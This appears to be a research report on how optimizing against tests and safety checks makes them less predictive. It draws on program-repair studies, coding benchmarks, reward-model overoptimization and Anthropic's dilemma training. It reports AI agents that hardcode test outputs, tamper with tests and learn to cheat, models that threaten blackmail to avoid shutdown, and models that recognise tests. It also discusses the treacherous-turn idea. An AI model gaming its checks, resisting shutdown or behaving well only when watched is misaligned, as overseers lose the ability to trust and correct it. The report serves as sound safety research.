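B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how steeply the cost of the unmeasured task rises as the teacher does more of it. With B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal to 1, the best bonus is 0.5 if the tasks compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) and 1.5 if they support each other (C₁₂ = −0.5). The best bonus can also be negative, which would be a penalty for good scores.

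Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail can't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor can move time freely between the two, the best linear contract contains no bonus for punctuality. This holds only because the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. Someone who would do nothing without a bonus would need a different contract.

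These models describe paid people, so applying them to screens is an analogy, though a useful one. In the 100-candidate example, the number of hidden faults stayed at 50 whatever the organization did about the visible ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a reason to expect that number to change. If working to pass the screen takes developers' time away from other work, some of the 10 sound candidates may acquire faults too, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

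AI training adjusts a model toward whatever scores well, so similar forces can operate there without anyone intending to game the test. The reply to MacDermott describes a case in which the rest of the training objective scores a misaligned model that fails the test about the same as one that passes. Even a small reward for passing could then produce a misaligned model that passes. If the rest of the objective already favors one of them by ten times the size of the reward, adding the reward may change little. MacDermott's argument rests on how easily a model can circumvent the test, but this has to be compared with how easily training can reach an aligned model.

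### Patching AI systems one fault at a time

Yudkowsky's version of the worry is about a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal. In the problem that Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* defines, developers penalize a bad plan, and the system then chooses the most similar plan that escapes the penalty.

The page illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. Once it is more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to researching a drug the penalty doesn't cover, building a separate machine to administer heroin, and finally paying humans to do it. The programmers extend the penalty each time, and the behaviour looks acceptable until the AI discovers more options. Eventually the AI becomes too capable for them to edit and finds a way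 to alter people's brains directly.

In this report's terms, every patch passes the screen and the repair fraction is zero. Yudkowsky gives three conditions for expecting this. First, the system must search for whatever satisfies its goal, so that blocking one route leads it to a similar one. Second, the set of possible actions must be too rich for anyone to list the bad ones, as it is in the real world but not in tic-tac-toe. Third, the developers must be unable to specify fully what they value. The problem doesn't arise for chess programs because the rules define winning exactly.

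The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the page, agreed that a system built to maximize some quantity minus a list of penalties looks doomed, but he thought sensible developers wouldn't build one for that reason. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will, in some form, search for a maximum over a rich set of options. If they won't, the argument is much weaker.

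*Context disaster* separately argues that safe behaviour in testing may not continue after release, even if developers only reject failing candidates and don't change them. It answers an objection, summarized by the philosopher John Danaher, that developers could test an AI thoroughly in a restricted environment and release it only if it proved safe. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another, when the draws give statistical guarantees only about the first. An AI that becomes more capable or leaves the restricted environment has options it lacked during testing, and a goal that led to good behaviour with few options may lead to bad behaviour with many. The AI may also see that its goals differ from its developers' and behave well until they can no longer stop it, which Yudkowsky calls a *treacherous turn*.

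Some of these failures would occur even if no one had optimized against the test, because the test never predicted late-stage results well. Patching makes matters worse because it can hide a problem without fixing it. Arbital describes developers who block one expression of an underlying tendency but leave the tendency in place, so it returns once the system has more options.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes how patching can hide problems from developers. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard, and the developers respond by making the program fail silently. Customers are no better off at first, and over time they probably do worse, because the developers can't see the problems they need to fix.

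Wentworth considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training AI models on people's ratings of their outputs, to be the same scheme. He concedes that it fixes some problems but says it makes the rest harder to notice. If he is right, a low repair fraction understates the damage, because the late failures, besides being more numerous, come without warning, which makes each one more expensive.

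Wentworth raises the objection that organizations create such incentives all the time, yet humanity has survived. He replies that organizations do constantly hide problems, and that disasters reveal some of them. He thinks humanity's survival shows only that twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. That is a fair reply about extinction, but the history of organizations is the right evidence for whether late failures become more frequent, and Wentworth does not count cases.

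### When one repair fixes several faults

All of these arguments depend on developers being able to remove a visible fault without fixing its cause. Often, removing the fault means fixing the cause too. For example, a mistake in shared code can produce ten different errors, of which the tests catch two. A programmer who corrects the mistake to pass the tests also removes the other eight.

The 100-candidate example can include this. Let *h* be the fraction of the 50 candidates with hidden faults that become sound because the work on visible faults also removed a shared cause, and let *g* be the fraction of the 10 sound candidates that the same work spoils. Then

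late failure rate = 0.9 − 0.4*f* − 0.5*h* + 0.1*g*

If half of the visible repairs are real (*f* = 0.5) and a fifth of the hidden faults disappear with them (*h* = 0.2), the late failure rate is 60%, compared with 83% under rejection. With more hidden faults than visible ones, even a modest *h* lowers the late failure rate a lot. Writers who worry about patching expect *f* and *h* to be close to zero for advanced AI, and their critics mostly doubt that anyone can know this in advance.

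Max Harms takes that position in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth. Harms imagines developers who start with a fairly capable AI that is roughly *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and helps people find its flaws. They try to make it fully corrigible by careful iteration. He accepts that training an AI to seem corrigible encourages things that only look like corrigibility, but argues that it also encourages corrigibility itself. Similarly, a teacher who rewards correct answers in algebra may get a student who cheats or memorizes tricks, but if the student also does well on harder questions, on essay questions, or alone in an empty room, each result makes it more likely that the student understands algebra.

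Wentworth answered that training on outputs doesn't directly shape how a system reaches them. An AI could learn to write reports that sound as if it had searched its own mind for problems, which may be easier than actually searching. More generally, he thinks that people who substitute an easy measurement for a hard one usually misunderstand how the two are related. He says fields that make progress anyway do so by avoiding the problem, for instance because enough customers can recognize a bad product. This explanation relies on the late stage, where developers can find out which of their repairs actually worked if failures are visible and survivable.

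The two are closer than this exchange suggests. Harms calls the project reckless and puts its chance of success at about 11%. He bases that figure on rough guesses about three separate dangers, which he describes as thinking out loud, and he claims only that failure is not certain. The target is also unusually hard, so the 11% can't be used to estimate the repair fraction for ordinary faults in software or in current AI models.

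*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) is more optimistic about current models. It argues that they are helpful and honest in most contexts, and that developers achieved this by training on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, such as the ratings of human or AI judges. It also argues that all alignment training optimizes some stand-in, and that the practical question is which ones to use. But it says the models still oversell unfinished work and make failures less obvious. We would expect these faults if judges' ratings reward work that looks good, so current models give some support to both sides.

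Very different behaviours of an AI model may also share a cause. Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes a model that Evans's team trained on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer. The model inferred that the facts described Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him, so narrow training had changed its whole persona. The interview also raises the possibility that good behaviour spreads in the same way, which would make *h* large. But a shared cause can spread harm as easily as repairs, and a careful safety check would have passed the 90 facts.

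*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends keeping some tests out of the repair process. Developers can use these held-out tests to check whether a repair removed a shared cause of failures or only blocked one expression of it. Removing the cause should reduce failures on both the visible and held-out tests, whereas blocking one expression will eliminate the visible failures and leave the held-out ones. The comparison works only if the two sets of tests have different blind spots, because a problem hidden from one test will also be hidden from a near copy of it.

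## Experiments: code written to pass visible tests

The repair fraction is unusually easy to measure in software, because researchers can let a programmer, a repair tool or an AI model work on code until it passes one set of tests, then run a held-out set. Held-out tests only approximate real use, and records of defects found after release show more directly how code performs there. But with held-out tests, researchers can vary the visible tests, and the amount of work done to pass them, while keeping the task the same.

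### Patches that fit one set of tests

Automated program repair tools, which predate today's AI coding agents, repeatedly change a faulty program until it passes its tests. Researchers had mostly judged the patches by the same tests the tools used to make them. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used separate tests. They collected 998 faulty student versions of six short programs assigned in an introductory course. Each assignment had two small test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

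Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, tried to fix these programs by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program. Each tool searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests and found one for nearly 60% of the programs it tried. For each tool, the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. At least half of the patched programs therefore still had a fault, so the repair fraction was at most one half.

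Some patches made programs worse. One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers, and it passed six of the instructor's seven tests. GenProg repaired it using only the generated tests, many of which contain repeated numbers, such as 0, 0 and 1. The patched program passed all of the generated tests but only five of the instructor's. It gave 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, which the original had got right. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, since the repair left the program worse than before. The risk was greatest for programs that were already nearly correct. In such programs, TrpAutoRepair broke more held-out tests than it fixed, and GenProg barely improved them.

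Patches did better on the held-out tests when the tools had more of the instructor's tests, and patches made with the instructor's tests did much better than patches made with the generated ones. The students' own final programs also failed many held-out tests, with no statistically significant difference from the tools' patches. These students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals. Le, Thung and colleagues later found similar overfitting in the other main family of repair tools, which construct patches by logical analysis of the program.

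### Features that work separately but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 much larger programs to write, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each program, the agent received a written specification and visible tests, which it could run as often as it liked within its budget. Each visible test checks a single feature, while the held-out tests check combinations of features that the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test might need both in one query.

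Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the two scores:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. No gap exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, while some reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

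Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Most of the smallest tasks are in Python and nearly all of the largest are in C, so the programming language could also contribute.

The gap also differs from a late failure rate because it counts tests, not programs. A program that fails one held-out test in twenty has a small gap but might still be unacceptable to a customer who needs the feature that test checks. A reference program passes every test, so the tests can all be passed, but a test could still reject some other correct program.

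### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking. That seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails will also have a gap. The distinction matters when judging whether optimizing for the visible tests caused a failure. It did if the program special-cases those tests. But an agent that can't combine the features would probably have failed without visible tests too, and the tests only made its program look better than it was.

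Much of the evidence in *SpecBench* suggests that agents failed held-out tests because they lacked skill. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. The most common problem was that agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. For this reason, one database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of its held-out tests. Stronger models also had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores than weaker ones, although their visible scores were about the same. We would expect this if the gap mostly reflects a lack of skill, but the correlation covers only a handful of models, and their training may have differed in other ways too.

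An experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to combine the features but had lacked a reason to. (This task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement is about three tests.) On several other tasks the gap barely changed, which suggests that the combinations were too hard. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled with conflicting demands from the larger set of tests. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory, the better tests are those that one real improvement would pass together, but the theory assumes that the agent can make that improvement.

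A third explanation is that the visible tests leave out a whole requirement. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using an established suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, and the established suite contains only valid ones. The 14.5-point gap between the two scores is probably an underestimate, since 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the suite that had guided the compiler's development. If it passed all 150, it passed only about two thirds of the other held-out tests.

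*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of reward hacking. AI models play an arithmetic game in which they must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another with the test, and it can edit both. A wrong answer fails the unaltered test, so a model can pass with one only by tampering, for instance by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

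Khalifa and colleagues state that in ordinary programming problems, passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to prove reward hacking. They had another AI model look for code that copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers. Its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial. In one clear case, a function that should have calculated its result from any list of numbers returned 6 for one visible example, 14 for the other and 0 for everything else. They classed another program as an ordinary mistake because it used a general method but mishandled overlapping time intervals, which none of the visible tests contained.

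Inability and gaming can also occur together. In the arithmetic game, OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally tampered with the test when it could not find a solution. This fits the economic models of gaming, in which people cheat when honest work is the harder way to pass.

### What happens with more optimization

If optimizing against visible tests causes late failures, more optimization should cause more of these failures. Zhao and colleagues checked this by tracking the gap between visible and held-out scores as agents kept revising their programs. The typical gap never closed. It grew late in the search for some agents, and the worst gaps often grew too. But the gap can widen even when a program improves. If the visible score rises from 70% to 100% and the held-out score from 60% to 75%, the gap grows from 10 points to 25.

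In one run, however, the search clearly replaced a better program with a worse one. The agent had written a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that paired the visible test programs with their expected outputs, which it had obtained by running an existing compiler. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search selected it because selection depended only on visible test scores.

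In an earlier version of the same work, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each program on its own, and the late test was the speed of training a full AI model with it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps of optimization and by 58 points after 100. The tasks were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that more optimization produced more programs that passed the visible test but failed the late one. It doesn't show whether the late failure rate rose, because that also depends on how many programs passed the visible test at each point. Many of the failed programs may not have slowed training, since a program that left training speed unchanged also counted as a failure.

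Asking the agents to check their own work for exploits had mixed results. When they were told to check after every significant improvement in the visible score, the share of tasks where only the visible score improved fell from 79% to 59%. On a separate set of algorithm problems, that share rose from 44% to 65% with the same instruction.

Training a model on visible tests applies more pressure to pass them, because it changes the model itself. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small models on the arithmetic game and rewarded them for passing the test they could edit. Two learned to tamper with the test, while the other six got better at the game.

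The results changed when the researchers first taught the models to imitate examples written by o4-mini. They had kept only the examples that passed the test, about 15,600, but roughly 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models that had previously been honest then learned to cheat during the later training, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, that model almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the problems. Fewer than 200 cheating examples that the test failed to catch had therefore been enough to ruin its later, more expensive training. Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest even when trained on the cheating examples.

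A model with a lower pass rate on visible tests can still write better code. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect reward hacking in code generation, repeated training runs under different settings. In one setting, seven of ten runs produced models that passed the visible tests on at least 90% of problems but passed all the tests on about 2%. In another, seven of ten runs produced models that passed the visible tests on 42% to 55% of problems and passed all the tests on 23% to 45%.

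*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a similar change. The team added an automated check on the quality of training tasks and a monitor that tracked how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of a coding benchmark, the share of tasks that agents solved by hacking fell from 29% to under 1%, while the share they solved cleanly rose from 40% to 61%. If both are shares of the same total, the overall pass rate fell from 69% to about 61% even though agents solved more tasks cleanly.

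### When maintainers review code that passes

Human review comes closer to real use than a second set of tests does. In March 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a study of AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and hidden tests then check its patch.

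METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI patches, written by five models, as they would in their normal work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted, and they did not know who or what had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each AI model's approval rate by 68% to give a model that matched the human patches a score of 100%.

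After this adjustment, approval rates were about 24 points lower than test pass rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the difference was about 35 points. The models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, so these differences imply that reviewers would reject roughly 43% of passing patches with the adjustment and 63% without it. The adjustment is sensible because reviewers disagree about taste, but it assumes that they are equally inconsistent about human and AI work.

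METR's study hid the origin of the patches from its reviewers, who might have rejected more of the AI patches if they had known it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked 239 people how willing they would be to accept code revisions that had passed automated checks. For routine restructuring of code, 146 of them were less willing to accept a revision if AI had written it, and 21 were more willing.

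The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches passing the tests rose from 30 to 51. Many more patches passed both the tests and the review, but the maintainers also found more that had bugs or didn't solve the problem. The next model, Claude 4 Opus, had only slightly more final approvals. Many of its patches passed tests that earlier models had failed, but maintainers then objected to the quality of the code alone, such as its style. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly reduced those objections. Better test results therefore came with more functional failures in the first upgrade, and with milder or fewer problems in the next two.

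Approval rates also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test pass rates. METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when it counts only the best model at each point in time. Even strong evidence of a slower rise would not prove that passing patches had become more likely to be rejected. If maintainers always approve half of the passing patches, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 60% widens the gap between the two rates from 20 points to 30, but the share of passing patches they reject stays at 50%.

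The agents could not see the tests that graded them, so they could not directly tailor their code to those tests. The study therefore measures how well a hidden test predicts approval, and only indirectly what happens when people or models optimize against it. METR also notes that it used one benchmark and one agent setup, that the tasks were old, and that the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and might have recognized some of the human patches. The agents had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with the agents' code and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

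Approval rates vary a lot in actual projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 patches that AI agents submitted to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Projects accepted 83% of the patches from OpenAI Codex and 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot. These figures are hard to compare with METR's because people choose which tasks to give each agent, and projects accept simple changes, such as documentation, more readily. Some newer benchmarks try to measure acceptability directly. The one described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* grades patches on whether a project could merge them and scores any patch with a serious fault zero.

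### Tests that reject sound work

Coding tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems (about 82, or a sixth of the whole benchmark). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

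METR had found a much smaller problem. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI chose problems that its model kept failing, which makes faulty tests more likely. OpenAI also counted every problem whose tests could reject correct work, whereas METR counted cases in which the tests had done so.

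An overly strict test can favour a model trained on the answer. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions, presumably because they had appeared in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. While working on one of them, it recalled the name of a setting from a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the description didn't mention it. A programmer who solved the same problem without that knowledge would probably have failed the tests.

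OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that incomplete work can pass. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every other task.

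## Experiments: AI models trained on cases like the safety test

### Optimizing against a learned reward

Running a program on a second set of tests costs almost nothing. Checking whether a chatbot's answers are good is much more expensive because it usually takes human judges, and tracking quality through a long optimization would take a great many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using an AI model in place of the human judges. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It picked the better of two answers many thousands of times, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, much as developers normally train them on human choices. They then optimized a chatbot's answers to score well on one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.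 The smaller model acted as the early screen and the gold model as the late stage.

The researchers optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, which is close to rejecting, the chatbot writes *n* answers to each question and the researchers keep only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, which is close to modifying, training adjusts the chatbot so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

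With both methods, the gold score first rose and then could fall, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original chatbot's. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

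reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The original chatbot scores 0, α sets the early gain, and β sets the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In that formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α / 2β and returns to 0 when *d* is twice as large. Between those two points, the answers are worse than if the researchers had stopped at the peak but still better than the original chatbot's. The answers become worse than the original chatbot's only past the second point, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law.

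Selection alone would rarely go far enough to bring the gold score back to 0. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 samples and only 10 for 60,000. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 samples, returning it to 0 would take four times the divergence, or tens of billions of samples per question. In reinforcement learning, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so developers can go much further without noticing any extra computation.

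Reinforcement learning also needs more divergence for the same improvement, which makes divergence a poor basis for comparing the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores on the smaller reward model. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between that score and the gold score, but it reached a higher gold score at its peak. This is some evidence against generalizing from MacDermott's example, in which training on a test spoils it far more than selecting with it does. But the faults in this experiment were mediocre answers, while MacDermott was worried about hidden misalignment.

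Reward models gave higher gold scores when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, according to a review of the field by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Others reduced the fall by combining several reward models or by scoring uncertain answers pessimistically. Aouad and colleagues ask how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. They prove that, in a simplified model, the improvement in true quality is at most

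σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The reason for the second limit is simple. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and reveal nothing about any others, so the best that anyone can do is pick the best relevant answer among those compared. Extra data raises this limit slowly. Even if every answer is relevant to every question, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

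In the simplified model, the qualities of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models do learn from similar answers, but their results still fit the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern well. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter model, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. A developer who keeps optimizing after the data has run out should therefore expect little further improvement and may make the answers worse.

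### The same kind of dilemma, or a different kind

After safety training, a chatbot may answer familiar questions better but still behave badly in unfamiliar situations. The training generalizes *narrowly* if it improves behaviour only in cases like the training cases, and *broadly* if it also improves behaviour in quite different cases. Narrow generalization corresponds to a patch that removes a visible fault but not its cause. Because these experiments follow individual models, their failure rates are the share of situations in which a model misbehaves, not the share of models that fail.

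In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several developers sometimes acted in seriously unethical ways in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this behaviour in its Claude models.

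The researchers first asked where the misbehavior came from. Training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have been left over from the model's initial training on general text, which includes many stories about AIs that turn on people. They concluded that the second explanation was largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat in which the model didn't use software tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it left gaps when the model had to act by itself. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a dilemma about research sabotage when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude.

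To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the safety test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only responses in which the agent did not take the unethical option. After training, they measured misbehaviour on three tests in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training text below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

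| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, although every example showed an agent refusing an offer much like those in the test. The responses in the third row came from a model with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The agents in both sets of examples behaved well, but those in the second set more often explained why. The results were similar when both sets had the same number of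 examples, so the improvement did not come from having more of them.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour as a held-out test. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, even when it brought the three test scores close to perfect. All the versions started from the same model, so the design gives good evidence that the added training caused the test scores to improve and that this particular improvement did not extend to the audit.

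This is the clearest experimental example of optimization that makes a safety test less useful. If a developer tries 20 independent dilemmas on a model that misbehaves in 22% of them, there is a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 18%. A developer whose model has improved only on the test will therefore probably see no failures there, even though the risk elsewhere is about the same. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason. They do not report that it made behaviour elsewhere worse, so the result fits the weak form of Goodhart's law better than the strong one. Failures could still do more damage without the warning, because developers who trust the score may release the model with fewer precautions.

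Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one because the two models differ in many other ways. The near-zero rate is also hard to interpret because Sonnet 4.5 can recognise tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed this recognition. Interfering with a model's internal workings can change more than its awareness, so the 8% figure is not a clean measure of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it believed the situation was real.

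### Why advice carried over further

In the most successful training data, people faced the dilemmas and the AI only advised them. In one example, a security specialist at a power company wants automated defences to act more freely because attackers exploit the delay while staff approve each response. Claude declines to pick a new limit by itself. It asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests approving some defensive measures in advance and keeping human approval for the most disruptive ones.

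This looks very little like an AI agent deciding whether to commit blackmail, but training on 3 million tokens of such advice improved the test scores as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall misbehaviour score in the audit. In this case, optimizing a model's behaviour produced an improvement that a held-out test confirmed.

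The advice format alone did not produce this result, which depended much more on the quality of the answers than on the quality of the questions. Claude wrote a first response to each question, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate on the three tests was 19%, only slightly lower than with no added training. When they instead left out an earlier step that improved the questions, the rate rose only to 2%.

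Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning. That is plausible, but rewriting an answer can also change its tone, detail and judgement, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasoning. The researchers also compared many sets of training data on the three tests, so the best set's score on those tests is probably a little too high because of the optimizer's curse. The audit is better evidence of broad generalization, although it also consists of simulated situations, and the researchers used an older version of it.

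Other training that didn't cover the test cases also helped. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had completed only its initial training and trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. After some general chat training, its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. None of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail or the other temptations in the tests, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

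To test whether later reinforcement learning would erode these improvements, the researchers prepared several versions of a smaller model and gave each further training meant to prevent harmful behaviour. The versions that started out better stayed better. This training covered only part of what a released model goes through, and the researchers say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards where its training encourages it.

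Kutasov and colleagues also modified ordinary chat training, leaving users' harmful requests as they were but adding descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for answering the request, but scores on the three tests still improved somewhat faster than with plain chat. This supports their diagnosis that the earlier safety training covered too narrow a range of situations, and suggests that more varied training can help even if it doesn't copy the test.

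### Optimizing several tests at once

The similar dilemmas were all modelled on one kind of test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied optimization against a more varied set of tests. They had AI agents try to improve small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each of ten problems, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks.

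For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0. The agents had to make progress on every benchmark to score above 0. For jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), the benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three different ways, so a defence against only one disguise scored 0.

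Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on another benchmark, which they had never mentioned to the agents. For all ten problems, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on this held-out one. If each method had been equally likely to help or hurt, all ten would have helped about once in a thousand times. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the comparisons made with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult multi-turn conversations. They still helped when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

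The study also offers some evidence on whether more optimization is worse. Petri results improved as scores on the visible benchmarks rose. If failures had only moved out of sight, Petri results would have stayed flat or worsened. But when the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. The same kind of agent working on the same kind of problem could therefore produce narrow or broad improvements, depending on the variety of tests it had to satisfy.

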